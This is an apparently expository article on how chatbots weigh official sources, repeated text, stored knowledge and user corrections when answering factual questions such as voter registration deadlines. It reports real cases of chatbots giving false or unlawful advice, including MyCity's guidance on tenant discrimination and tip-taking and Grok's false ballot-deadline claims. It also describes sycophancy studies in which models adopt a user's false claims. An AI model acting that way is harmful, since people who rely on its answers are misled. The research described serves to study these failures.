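Soon after the launch, Dan Neidle, founder of the think tank Tax Policy Associates, criticised several of the chatbot's tax answers. LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice* describes two of them. In one, Neidle asked whether a £1,000 rise from a salary of £99,000 would affect his eligibility for tax-free childcare. The chatbot said he would remain eligible because "the scheme does not have an upper income limit". In fact, parents lose eligibility at a threshold of £100,000. Whether or not someone earning exactly that amount is eligible, the chatbot's reason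 was false, and a parent who relied on it could accept a larger rise without expecting to lose the benefit.

Neidle also asked whether he would have to declare and pay tax on the sale of two MacBooks for £1,300. The chatbot said it depended on whether the profit was subject to capital gains tax. Neidle called the answer "stupid" because that tax does not apply to a MacBook. Ian Murray, the minister responsible, responded that the service was much more accurate than the human alternative. Two answers chosen by a critic are not enough to estimate how often the chatbot makes such errors, and an overall accuracy rate does not measure how serious they are.

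It is unclear from the published answers whether retrieval missed the passage with the income limit or the model received it and still answered wrongly. Either way, telling the model to prefer official sources would not have helped, because it had only official text.

People may also be less likely to check an answer when its text comes from an official source. In earlier research by the Government Digital Service (GDS, 2024), some users believed answers could not be wrong because the information came from GOV.UK. GDS responded by explaining hallucination to new users before they started, and the current version links to the guidance behind each answer.

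New York City had more serious trouble with MyCity, a chatbot for business owners that the city launched in 2023 using Microsoft's Azure AI. Journalists at The Markup and The City found that it advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants with federal housing vouchers and told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips, both of which are illegal. VICE's *NYC's New Mayor Is Killing the City's Faulty, Sketchy Chatbot* (2026) reports that Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in January 2026, called the chatbot "functionally unusable," put its cost at around half a million dollars, and closed it. A notice on its page now directs visitors to the city's main website.

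MyCity was an early system, and Einarsson and colleagues believe that such confidently wrong advice has become less common as models have improved. The reported answers do not include the text the model had retrieved, so they are weaker evidence about errors in using official documents than the evidence from GOV.UK Chat. They are still evidence that a chatbot carrying a government's name can give unlawful advice.

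### Sending the voter to the official site

An assistant can also direct the voter to the official website to read the deadline there. US election officials asked for this in 2024, after Grok, the chatbot on the social media platform X, gave out false information.

President Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race on 21 July 2024. Within hours, posts from Grok were circulating that claimed the ballot deadline had already passed in nine states, which would have prevented his party from replacing him on the ballot there. The claim was false for all nine. Engadget's *X's Grok chatbot is misleading voters about the presidential election* reports that Grok cited a post on X by a conservative commentator, so the error apparently came from a page it had retrieved.

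The secretaries of state of Minnesota, Michigan, New Mexico, Pennsylvania and Washington, who oversee their states' elections, wrote to Musk on 5 August (Office of the Minnesota Secretary of State, 2024). They pointed out that Grok had repeated the claim for more than a week before X corrected it on 31 July. They asked X to direct users with election questions to CanIVote.org, a site run by the National Association of Secretaries of State.

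X chose to refer users to a different site, the federal government's Vote.gov. On 21 August it told Minnesota that people who used election-related terms would now get this referral, according to the Office of the Minnesota Secretary of State (2024). Grok displayed the referral before its own answer, according to Fortune (2024). Such a referral gives voters a way to check the answer, but it does not affect which pages the model retrieves or what it writes, so Grok could have shown the link and then repeated the same false claim from the same post.

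It is unclear whether Grok still does this. In *AI Election Policy*, Prem and Kshirsagar (2026) found no published policy on AI and elections for Grok in October 2026 and no announced change to the 2024 referral. They did not test the chatbot, and they name Vote.gov in one place and Vote.org, a different website, in another.

Recent tests suggest that Grok often refers users to good sources but is not especially accurate. When de la Fuente and colleagues put misleading claims about elections to Grok 4.3 in June, it pointed to reliable sources more than 90% of the time and never cited a post on X. But only 66% of its English answers to ordinary voter questions were accurate and complete. They used the API, so voters using the app may get different answers. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes another test, in which nearly 52%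 of Grok's answers to election questions contained a factual error, the highest rate among four chatbots.

Other companies combine referrals with changes to the information the model uses. Prem and Kshirsagar report that OpenAI gets voting information for ChatGPT from Democracy Works, a nonpartisan nonprofit, and live results from the Associated Press. Anthropic shows a banner that directs voters to TurboVote, a Democracy Works service, and has Claude search the web when users ask about live results. A vetted data feed works like a small curated corpus that somebody keeps up to date, so it can correct the date in the answer as well as give the voter a place to check it. Prem and Kshirsagar did not test whether these arrangements work, and de la Fuente and colleagues caution that their June results may not fully reflect them.

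In tests by States United in January and February 2026, ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election website in 88.2% of answers about where to vote but in only 33.6% of answers to other questions. States United's explanation is that an assistant cannot work out someone's polling place without their address, so it has to send them to the state's lookup tool. For a registration deadline, an assistant can supply the date itself and leave out the official site.

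A product change can also remove the referral. Google's written summaries mentioned the state's site in 55.6% of responses until early February, when Google began replacing many of the summaries with lists of links. The average number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6, but none of the lists included text recommending the state's site.

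## How a model weighs an official source against conflicting text

A model that searches for the registration deadline may retrieve both the electoral commission's page, which gives 15 March, and a forum post, which gives 1 March. Telling the model to use the commission's information helps here only if the commission's name makes the model more likely to answer 15 March. In experiments on such conflicts, an official source's name usually makes the model more likely to give that source's answer, but the number of times a claim appears often has a larger effect.

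### The effect of a source's name

Schuster and colleagues measured this effect in 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. They used 373 fictional people, buildings, organisations and other entities so that the models could not rely on stored knowledge. They changed one attribute at a time, such as a date of birth, to an equally plausible value, producing 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions. The sources were also fictional, and included government bodies (such as a civil registry), local newspapers, named individuals, and social media users with handles like @GrantedMortal7505.

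Each prompt contained two tables that disagreed about one value, and the model had to pick a value by answering A or B. The researchers recorded the probabilities of the two letters, once with no sources named and once with a source above each table. Source preference is the difference:

SP = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

Here P(A) is the probability of "A" divided by the combined probability of "A" and "B".

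Suppose the first table gives 15 March (answer A) and the second gives 1 March (answer B). Without sources, a model gives "A" a probability of 0.42 and "B" 0.28, so P(A), which is A's share of the total, is 0.42/0.70, or 0.60. With the commission named above the first table and a forum user above the second, the probabilities are 0.54 and 0.18, so P(A) is 0.54/0.72, or 0.75. The source preference is the difference between the two values of P(A), 15 percentage points. Subtracting the value without sources removes the model's existing preference for 15 March, which may be due only to that table coming first. Schuster and colleagues also ran every pair in the opposite order. If the source preference in that order is 11 points, the average is 13.

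All 13 models favoured a table with any named source over one marked as having no source. When both tables had sources, each model's preferences formed a consistent ranking, and 11 of the 13 placed both government and newspapers above both individuals and social media users. The combined ranking put government first and newspapers second. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger stated circulation and social media users with more followers. The circulation advantage disappeared when the researchers presented the figure as an article number, so the models were not simply responding to a large number.

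A model can rank sources consistently even when the differences between them are small. In Gemma-3-4B, government sources had an advantage of 29.6 points over no source, but only 3.4 points over social media users. A model that gave the forum's date a 60% chance without sources would still favour that date after a 3.4-point shift away from it.

A source's effect can also depend on the subject. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 Nano and ten small open models pairs of texts with the same content and different source labels. The models chose the text labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the texts were medical papers, but only 19% of the time when they were computer vision papers. An electoral commission's name may likewise count for more on a question about elections than on other questions,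 although neither experiment included a real electoral authority.

A model's answer about which source is more credible does not reliably predict which one it will follow. Schuster and colleagues asked the same 13 models about source credibility without showing them conflicting tables. They tested 15 contrasts between sources in each model, for a total of 195 cases. In 139 cases, the stated preference matched the direction of the one measured with conflicting tables and was stronger. In 38, it went significantly the other way. For example, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B favoured information from younger people over that from older people, but rated older people as more credible when asked. An operator who wants to know whether an assistant favours official pages therefore needs to test it on conflicting pages.

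These results come from multiple-choice questions in English, which the models answered without step-by-step reasoning. A model that writes out its reasoning might weigh sources differently. Adding the option "Can't be answered" did not change how 11 of the 13 models ranked the sources. The models tested are older and mostly much smaller than those behind current assistants.

### Repetition can outweigh the source

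In an ordinary web search, the commission's page may be the only result with the correct date, while several other sites have copied the wrong date. Schuster and colleagues simulated this by pairing one government table with conflicting information from social media users, the kind of source their models favoured least. They presented the social media information in three ways.

| Text opposing the single government table | Average change in source preference |
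|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 33.9 points |
| The same table twice, both times from the same user | 30.0 points |
| One table that names both users as its sources | 6.2 points |

In the first two arrangements, all 13 models switched to the social media answer. In the third, they kept the government's answer, although two users supported the other answer there too. The models evidently responded much more to the repeated text than to the number of independent sources. Given the 13-point preference in the worked example, a 30-point change would put the forum's date ahead by 17 points.

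Repetition also helped text with no source, which mostly overrode attributed text that appeared only once. This matters for retrieval because the same page can enter the context several times, for instance when a search returns both the original and a copy on another site. Software can delete exact duplicates before the model processes them, but real copies often differ in wording. Schuster and colleagues also caution that removing repeated information without considering its source would not always be appropriate. If five regional election offices independently confirm a date, their agreement is evidence that the date is correct.

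### Instructions and fine-tuning against repetition

Schuster and colleagues tried two instructions. One was to identify the sources behind each answer and assess their credibility before deciding. The other was the same, with an added warning that simple repetition should not influence the choice. Both moved the models back towards the government's answer, the second slightly more, but in most cases not far enough to restore the original ranking. The exception was the largest Llama model, with 70 billion parameters. The similarly sized Qwen2.5-72B did not recover in the same way.

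They then fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, to give the same answers with and without repetition. The original model served as the teacher and a lightly modified copy as the student. For each conflict, U is the prompt with each table once and R is the same prompt with one table repeated. Training minimised

L = 0.2 · D(teacher on U, student on U) + 0.8 · D(teacher on U, student on R)

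where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The first term keeps the student close to the original model on ordinary prompts. The second penalises it when repetition changes its answer. If the teacher gives the commission's date a probability of 0.7 without repetition, the student has to learn to give it about 0.7 even when the forum's table appears twice.

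The researchers fine-tuned the model only on newspapers and named individuals, then tested it with the credibility instruction on government and social media sources. When government information competed with repeated information that had no source, the effect of repetition fell 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. When government information competed with social media, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, while the preference for government rose from 3.4 to 9.1. By subtraction, a repeated social media claim went from leading the government claim by about 30 points to trailing it by about 2.

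The comparison favours fine-tuning, but the main result came from combining fine-tuning with an instruction in one small model. Voters and most operators can't change a model's weights, as fine-tuning requires, so they are limited to giving instructions and changing the retrieved text.

### Why some instructions change the weight of a source

Results from other experiments differ on how much an instruction can change a source's influence. For each of 3,855 events, Khan and colleagues gave each model three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet, and asked it to select one. Swapping the outlets' names among the articles noticeably changed the selection. Telling the models not to favour any particular news source changed the selection very little, and sometimes increased the share of left-leaning and centrist outlets.

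Instructions worked better when the same researchers had models choose among Amazon sellers. Telling GPT-4.1 Nano to prioritise price raised how often it picked the cheapest offer from 48.4% to 70%, and telling it to prioritise speed raised how often it picked the fastest from 53.9% to 69.3%.

*Brand-as-Memory* (Liao and Cao, 2026) found a larger effect in vision-language models, which process images as well as text. Liao and Cao made screenshots of news articles, varying the outlet named at the top and the quality of the sourcing. Well-sourced versions attributed the facts to named people and public records, while badly sourced versions gave the same facts with anonymous attributions and sensational wording. They then asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether this was "a credible, trustworthy news source" and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

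The outlet affected the answer about 1.8 times as much as the sourcing did. A badly sourced article under a reputable name averaged 1.58 on the log-odds scale, or an 83% chance of "Yes" against "No". A well-sourced article under a disreputable name averaged −1.00, or about 27%. When the researchers asked instead whether the article cited specific sources, the model's answers depended almost entirely on the sourcing rather than the outlet, so the model could tell well-sourced articles from badly sourced ones.

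Liao and Cao tried two ways to reduce the outlet's influence. Instructing the model to weigh only the evidence in the article and ignore who published it cut the gap between reputable and disreputable outlets by 89%, from 5.79 to 0.65. Steering, in which software adds a chosen pattern to the model's internal activations while it processes the article, cut the gap by 41%, to 3.44, and kept three-quarters of the model's sensitivity to the sourcing. Much stronger steering cut the gap to 0.23, so the instruction outperformed only the moderate steering. The instruction is more practical, though, because anyone can type it.

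Differences between the tasks could explain why an instruction worked so well here and so poorly with the news selections. Liao and Cao's instruction gave the model another criterion, the evidence in the article, and the articles clearly differed on it. The instructions about price and speed did the same for the Amazon sellers. But an instruction not to favour any outlet removes one reason for choosing an article without supplying another. The question about screenshots also asked about the news *source*, which can reasonably be judged by the outlet's name, and the instruction about evidence in effect replaced it with a question about the article.

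The 89% figure from the screenshots is hard to apply to the voter's case because Liao and Cao wanted the model to disregard the publisher, while the voter wants the model to consider it. When two pages each state a date in a single line, the publisher may be the main evidence for judging between them. The tables in the experiment by Schuster and colleagues were closer to this case, and instructing the model to assess credibility helped only partly there.

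### Source preference in search agents

In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tested 12 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, in a more realistic setting. Each model worked as an agent that wrote its own search queries, received up to ten results, and selected products, hotels or academic papers for 4,822 requests. The study shows that a source's name still affects recent models, though it did not cover official sources or factual questions.

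To separate the effect of the source from that of the item's quality, the researchers compared items that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position in the list. They calculated how much more or less often the agent selected items from each website than from an average one. Every model favoured some websites and avoided others in all three areas. All 12 favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target, another general retailer. Newer models in the Qwen and Llama families had stronger preferences than older ones, and Khan and colleagues found stronger preferences in larger models.

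These preferences could outweigh a real difference in quality. Song and colleagues looked at pairs where one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent selected exactly one. The median agent chose the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a favoured website and the better one came from an avoided website, 2% when the websites were swapped, and 19% when both websites were neutral.

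Different websites offer different goods, so the researchers also swapped the source labels and left the titles and descriptions unchanged. Displaying the favoured source raised an item's selection rate in every model and every area, by 2.5 to 64.7 percentage points. In most models, the web address alone accounted for most of the effect. An electoral commission's address could therefore influence an agent even if the page's text never names the commission.

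A model may learn to prefer a source because that source happened to accompany good answers in training. Song and colleagues trained three small models on 5,000 pairs of products labelled with invented shop names, always rewarding the choice of the better product. When one shop's name was on the better product in 80% of pairs, the models later chose that shop 70–75% of the time between two equally good products. When its name was on the better product in only 20% of pairs, they chose it 25–29% of the time. With an even split, they showed no preference. The training never rewarded the name itself, but the models had learned to use it to predict which product was better.

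Song and colleagues also tested two instructions for cases where the user had set a price limit and the listings gave no prices. Without either instruction, five models chose the favoured shop's product 69–96% of the time. Telling them that the shop's address was unrelated to the price changed this rate by at most 1.3 percentage points. Telling them that the other shop was usually cheap lowered it by 7.4 to 22.5 points. Adding an identical price to both listings lowered it by 2.8 to 28.3 points.

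This fits the explanation that the screenshots and the news articles suggest. Telling a model to disregard a source seems to have little effect when the context gives it no other basis for deciding, and giving it a different assumption or the missing fact seems to have more. For the voter, "the electoral commission sets the deadline, so its page overrides other sites" might therefore work better than "don't trust unreliable websites". None of these experiments compared those two instructions, and even with the best replacement assumption, the favoured shop stayed ahead in most models.

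### A document against stored knowledge

If the voter instead pastes only the commission's page, nothing in the context contradicts 15 March. The page then conflicts only with the model's stored knowledge, which has the date as 1 March.

Early studies differed widely on how often models follow a passage that contradicts what they learned in training. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one and found that seven models ignored the passage about 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the wrong answer, and models followed them about 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* compares these studies and attributes the difference to coherence. A passage that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome but still mentions the Seine contains clues against its own claim, while a passage written from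 scratch can avoid them. An electoral commission's page should be coherent in this sense, so the 96% figure is the better guide to how models will treat it.

The paper, a preprint by a single researcher, also includes tests of five newer models on 450 questions, such as who directed a film. When a single false sentence preceded the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. In another test, the conversation already contained the model's own answer, and the next message stated that a new source disagreed. Claude then followed the false sentence 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. The statement that a source disagreed, which was absent from the first test, may account for part of this drop.

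The second arrangement resembles a conversation in which a voter pastes the page after the assistant has already said 1 March. A voter who pastes it before asking, or at the start of a new conversation, may have slightly better odds of getting a correct answer.

All five models also kept their answers more often when the subject was well known, as measured by Wikipedia page views. When its earlier answer was in the conversation, Llama 4 Maverick followed the false sentence on 84.6% of questions about little-known subjects and 53.8% of questions about well-known ones. A local registration deadline is obscure by this standard, so a model will probably give up its answer about one easily.

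*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a keynote paper, gives one reason to doubt that, because it suggests that facts which change over time leave contradictory versions in the stored knowledge. Marjanović and colleagues found in 2024 that whether a fact changes over time predicted a model's resistance to a document better than the subject's popularity did. A deadline that moves at each election is one of these changing facts. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, how often people edited a subject's Wikidata entry made no difference, but most of the questions concerned stable facts about creative works.

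*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) mentions earlier research in which a model's agreement with a text depended partly on how confidently the text stated its claim. This effect may apply mainly to artificial examples, since a later study of real documents found almost no relationship between assertive wording and whether models used the text.

Instructions about which source to use had the largest effect. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* reports that models followed a false sentence in a document nearly 100% of the time when told to answer only from that document, and between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model, when told to use their own knowledge. Telling a model to rely on a supplied page therefore works much better than the earlier results on competing sources might suggest, because the model has to follow one document rather than weigh several.

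However, every document in these tests was false. A score of 99% means the model nearly always gave up its own answer for a wrong one, and the same readiness would help the voter only because the commission's page is correct. The tests also used a single sentence instead of a full page, and software scored the answers by looking for matching names. The tests therefore do not measure whether a model would find the right date in a long document with several dates.

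When a document conflicts with an answer stored in the model, some attention heads, which carry information from one part of the text to another, mainly promote the document's answer, while others mainly promote the stored one. *Memory vs. Context?* describes a finding that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. Adjusting one head is therefore unlikely to reliably make a model defer to a document.

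### When it pays to follow the document

A model that always follows the document will repeat the document's errors. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, tested this with questions whose context came from a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as links between entities. They kept each question the same and varied the context, which could be right, incomplete, wrong, or a mixture of right and wrong. When the context was wrong, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B correctly answered only 8.2% of the questions it got right without context. For Llama-3.1-8B the figure was 12.0%. Llama mostly declined to answer these questions, and it repeated or invented a wrong answer about 20% of the time.

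Whether to follow the document depends on how often documents of that kind are right. Pham Van and Tran score a system by its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, with declined questions counting as zero. If π is the share of contexts that are right, any rule that ignores π has an average score of

S(π) = π · S(1) + (1 − π) · S(0)

where S(1) is its score when every context is right and S(0) its score when every context is wrong.

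With Qwen, methods that followed the context scored between 64 and 72 on right contexts and between −57 and −74 on wrong ones. With round figures of 70 and −65, the average score is about 63 if 95% of contexts are right (0.95 × 70 − 0.05 × 65) and 2.5 if only half are. Without any context, Qwen answered 43.4% of the questions correctly and 44.6% incorrectly, a score of −1.2. On these figures, following the context scores higher than relying on stored knowledge whenever more than about 47% of contexts are right.

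An electoral commission's current pages should be far above that threshold, so a rule of following them is sensible. The same rule could work badly if applied to everything a web search returns. An instruction to rely on official sources can be understood as information about π, namely that one source is right much more often than the others.

The size of the disagreement between a model and its context does not show which of them is right. AdaCAD strengthens the influence of the context in proportion to how far the context changes the model's probabilities for the next token. In Llama, on wrong contexts, this change averaged 0.375 when the model's own answer was right and 0.367 when it was not. AdaCAD had the best score of any method on right contexts. When the context was wrong and Llama could answer the question unaided, AdaCAD gave a wrong answer 69.7% of the time, mostly where the model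 would otherwise have declined to answer.

Pham Van and Tran built a system that first collects the model's own knowledge and estimates how reliable each piece is. It then weighs that knowledge against the context using π, the share of contexts the operator expects to be right. The system declines to answer if no candidate answer has a better than even chance of being right. With π set to the true share, it outscored the best existing method at every mixture of right and wrong contexts they tested, by up to 26 points. An operator would have to estimate that share, and could get it wrong.

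The advantage disappeared on questions where the model lacked the relevant knowledge. These probably include many questions about local deadlines. If the model has no reliable date of its own to compare with the one on the page, weighing the two more carefully cannot improve the answer, and the answer's accuracy depends on the page.

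## What user feedback repairs within a conversation

A voter who doesn't have the commission's page to paste can still reply to the wrong date by asking the assistant to answer again, objecting that 1 March is wrong, or stating that the deadline is 15 March. Only the last reply gives the model a specific answer, right or wrong, that it can repeat. On short factual questions, models corrected most of their errors when the reply contained the right answer and very few when it did not.

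### Objecting and supplying an answer

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, put 200 trivia questions to Qwen2.5-7B, kept its first answers fixed, and varied only the user's next message. The model had answered 119 correctly and 81 incorrectly.

| User's next message | Errors repaired (of 81) | Correct answers lost (of 119) | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 0 | 5 | 57.0% |
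| Agrees with the model and asks again | 2 | 8 | 56.5% |
| Objects without giving an answer | 12 | 71 | 30.0% |
| States the right answer | 57 | 10 | 83.0% |
| Objects and states the right answer | 65 | 15 | 84.5% |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 | 21.5% |
| Objects and states a wrong answer | 0 | 30 | 44.5% |

When the user gave only the right answer, the model corrected 57 errors, and adding an objection raised this only to 65. An objection alone corrected 12 errors and lost 71 correct answers, presumably because it prompted the model to change its answer without indicating the right one. Most of the apparent losses after the user states the right answer are scoring errors.

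The exact wording of a message mattered much less than whether it named the right answer. Tran tried 27 everyday rewordings on the same conversations. Messages that named the right answer corrected the model on 27.5% of all questions, while messages that named no answer did so on 2.6%. The maximum possible was about 40%, since the model had already answered the rest correctly. Even a tentative "I think it's" followed by the right answer corrected the model on 29.5% of questions, compared with 4.5% for "I think you might be off".

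Tran found the same pattern in six other open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families. Objecting and stating the right answer always repaired at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing did.

A model's stated confidence doesn't reliably show whether a correction worked. When the user objected and gave the right answer, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose by 25 percentage points, but its stated confidence fell by 15.

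### Errors that survive a second request

Qwen2.5-7B still answered all 81 questions wrong after the user asked again, and Tran tried several ways of repairing these errors. Asking again up to the fifth turn of the conversation repaired two. Starting a fresh chat with the original question repaired none, and neither did giving the model the option to abstain. With that option, the model abstained on 94% of these questions, but also on 62% of the questions it had been getting right.

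Supplying the right answer repaired 75–95% of the same errors, depending on the wording. Stating the answer with a hedge repaired 79%, and presenting it as a retrieved note repaired 93%. The model's weights don't change, so the repair lasts only for that conversation unless the assistant saves a note.

The fresh chat's failure is not very surprising, because Tran had the model pick the most probable token at each step. Asking the same question again in an empty context should therefore produce much the same answer. Consumer assistants usually add some randomness, so a voter who starts again may get a different date, though not necessarily the right one.

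Tran repeated the test on 590 persistent errors from four models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, after setting the method and a threshold in advance. No message without an answer string repaired as many as 15% of any model's errors. This result is slightly less secure because, under a different scoring method, one kind of message repaired exactly 15% of Llama-3-8B's errors. In larger samples collected later, asking again, starting afresh and giving the model the option to abstain each repaired about 2% or less.

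In all these tests, the user already knew the answer. To test whether real evidence would also work, Tran added one sentence to the conversation, taken from documents about the question. The best-matching sentence that contained the answer repaired 67–76% of persistent errors across the four models. The best-matching sentence without the answer repaired at most 12%, or 16% when a language model helped score the responses.

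Sentences without the answer also lowered accuracy, from 100% to between 30% and 78% depending on the model, when Tran inserted them after correct answers. Checking that a passage contains the answer before using it would prevent much of this loss, but doing so reliably would require already having the answer. A version that instead checked for the model's own answer repaired only 2–12% of errors.

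Tran did not test messages that name a source, so the effect of "check the official site" on an assistant without search is an inference. The message contains no date, so it most resembles a request to answer again or a mild objection. If it has the same effect as those, it would seldom change 1 March to 15 March, and it could make an assistant that had the right date abandon it. Naming the commission might help the model recall the date, but in the guideline experiment by Bazerbachi and colleagues, naming a source without supplying its text was usually not enough.

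If the assistant can search, the same message can lead it to a sentence that gives the deadline as 15 March. A page on the commission's site that explains how to register but omits the deadline would probably not help, even though it is official.

These results come from small and medium-sized open models that gave brief answers, and none of the messages asked for step-by-step reasoning. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that an uninformative challenge can lead a model to correct itself if it can reason before answering. Many current assistants do this, so a bare objection like "that's wrong" may work better on them than it did on Qwen2.5-7B, though reasoning cannot supply a date the model never learned.

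### Errors a model can find for itself

Feedback that doesn't give the correct answer is more useful when the model can work out what is wrong. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) uses 500 difficult requests, such as software problems and logic puzzles, with answers from OpenAI's o3. Gemini 3 Flash then planted errors in the answers by swapping cause and effect, deleting an essential detail, replacing a name or number, or reversing a condition. In one example, it removed the clause that limited a database command to deleting inactive users, so the command deleted every user.

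Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then revised the flawed answers, once with only an instruction to improve them and again with feedback of varying detail.

| Feedback | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Only that the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

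For Qwen3-8B, the study's main text lists 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with full feedback. The tables have different figures, but the gain is still more than 30 points. The two middle rows come from a smaller sample. Telling the model only that it was wrong had the weakest effect, adding 3.4 points for the large model and 10.3 for the small one. When the planted error was a swap of cause and effect, this feedback lowered Gemini 3 Flash's success rate from 84.8% to 79.6%.

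Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the errors without any feedback, while Qwen2.5-7B almost never repaired a persistent error unless it received the answer. The main reason is probably that the errors were of different kinds. A model that understands databases can see that a command deletes too much by comparing it with the request, but it can't tell from the words "the deadline is 1 March" that the date is wrong. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also instructed their models to analyse the answer before rewriting it, whereas Tran asked for a short reply. And the 81 errors in Tran's study had already remained after one request to answer again, which excludes any the model could easily repair.

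On 1,000 examples, feedback from real conversations also raised the share of problems fixed, from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B. These figures are less reliable, because another model judged whether each problem was fixed. It agreed well with human annotators on the planted errors (0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly on the real ones (0.24).

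Earlier research had concluded that user feedback was too noisy to be very useful, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute that conclusion to automated judges. They asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which of two revisions was better, without telling it what the error was. In 205 pairs, only the revision made with feedback had fixed the planted error, yet the judge preferred that revision 54.6% of the time. In the equivalent pairs from real conversations, it preferred the revision made with feedback 34% of the time.

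Judges seem to overlook the same errors that models fail to fix. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen3-8B's revisions, it preferred the repaired version in 87.7% of cases where it could fix the error unaided, and in 72.2% of cases where it had needed feedback. Judges also favoured polished writing, and revisions made without feedback focused more on style. An operator testing whether users' corrections improve deadline answers should therefore give the judge the commission's date. Otherwise the judge has to choose between 1 March and 15 March with no more information than the assistant had.

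### Feedback on each claim

Software can also write the feedback, using evidence from outside the model. FactCorrector, which Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026), in *FACTCORRECTOR*, describe, checks a long answer in six steps:

1. A model splits the answer into claims that each state one fact, and rewrites them so that each makes sense by itself.
2. The system searches the web for passages about each claim.
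3. A model estimates whether each passage supports or contradicts each claim, and whether the passages support or contradict one another.
4. The system combines these estimates into a probability that each claim is true. It labels a claim true above 0.5, false below 0.5 and unverified at exactly 0.5.
5. A model rewrites the answer, using a list of the false claims with the related passages and a list of the unverified claims.
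6. The system scores the new answer and keeps it if a larger share of its claims has support. It repeats the process until the share reaches a target or stops rising.

Step 4 accounts for the reliability of each source. Each claim starts with a probability of 0.5. A passage starts at 0.99 if its source is reliable and lower if not, so an operator could use these values to favour official pages.

Suppose the commission's page (0.99) contradicts "the deadline is 1 March" and a forum post (0.5) supports it. In a simplified version of the calculation, each link gives a weight of 0.95 to the combinations it allows and 0.05 to the one it rules out. Adding up the cases where the commission's page is reliable and where it is not gives a weight of 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.059 if the claim is true, and 0.95 if it is false. The forum post contributes 0.95 and 0.5 respectively, so

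P(1 March) = (0.059 × 0.95) / (0.059 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 0.11

and the system labels the claim false. With five such posts instead of one, the probability rises to 0.61 and the system labels it true. The full system is more robust than this because the commission's page would also count against the posts, but the example shows how repetition could still outweigh a source rated as almost certainly reliable.

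FactCorrector raised the share of supported claims in answers to everyday Reddit questions from 78% to 97% with Llama-3.3-70B and from 62% to 84% with gpt-oss-120b. Much of this gain did not need outside evidence, since the same models reached 95% and 72% when they corrected the answers from stored knowledge alone. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggest that the models had probably seen similar Reddit text in training. On biographies, where more of the facts are arbitrary, gpt-oss-120b made the answers less accurate when it relied on stored knowledge and more accurate with FactCorrector. Answers to history questions were already about 89% accurate, and the method barely improved them.

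In a less favourable human check of 30 answers, FactCorrector fixed 67.4% of the wrong claims but preserved only 60.9% of the correct ones. The average answer had 2.3 wrong claims and 4.4 correct ones, so the method fixed about 1.6 errors per answer but failed to preserve about 1.2 correct claims and only partly preserved others. The automatic score reflects little of this loss because it measures the share of remaining claims that have support, and deleting a correct claim hardly affects that share. The system that guided the corrections also computed the score, which probably inflates it further.

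In another test, the researchers gave the system 100 true claims along with supporting and contradicting passages. A judge model rated the "corrected" claim equivalent to the original in 60–87% of cases, depending on the model, so the system changed a fair number of claims that needed no correction.

### Accepting false corrections

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to adopt what the user says, whether or not it is true. If the assistant correctly says 15 March and the voter insists on 1 March, the assistant switches to the wrong date because of the same readiness to change its answer that helped in the original example.

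Researchers often measure changes from wrong to right together with changes from right to wrong. SycEval, a 2025 test described in *FIGS* (2026), challenges a model's answers to mathematical and medical questions with four increasingly forceful rebuttals. The first contradicts the answer, and the next three add, in turn, a claim of expertise, a justification and a fabricated citation. SycEval calls a change from wrong to right "progressive" sycophancy and the reverse "regressive". *PARROT* (2025) reports that the overall rate of sycophancy was near 58%, mostly progressive. *FIGS* objects that this total counts warranted corrections as failures. A model that changed 1 March to 15 March after a good argument would score as sycophantic.

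When a model changes its answer after user feedback, the new answer alone does not show why. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) labels a response "genuine agreement" when the user correctly says that 18 − 12 = 6 and the model repeats it, but a model that copied the user would give the same response. Testing the model with false claims as well can distinguish genuine agreement from copying.

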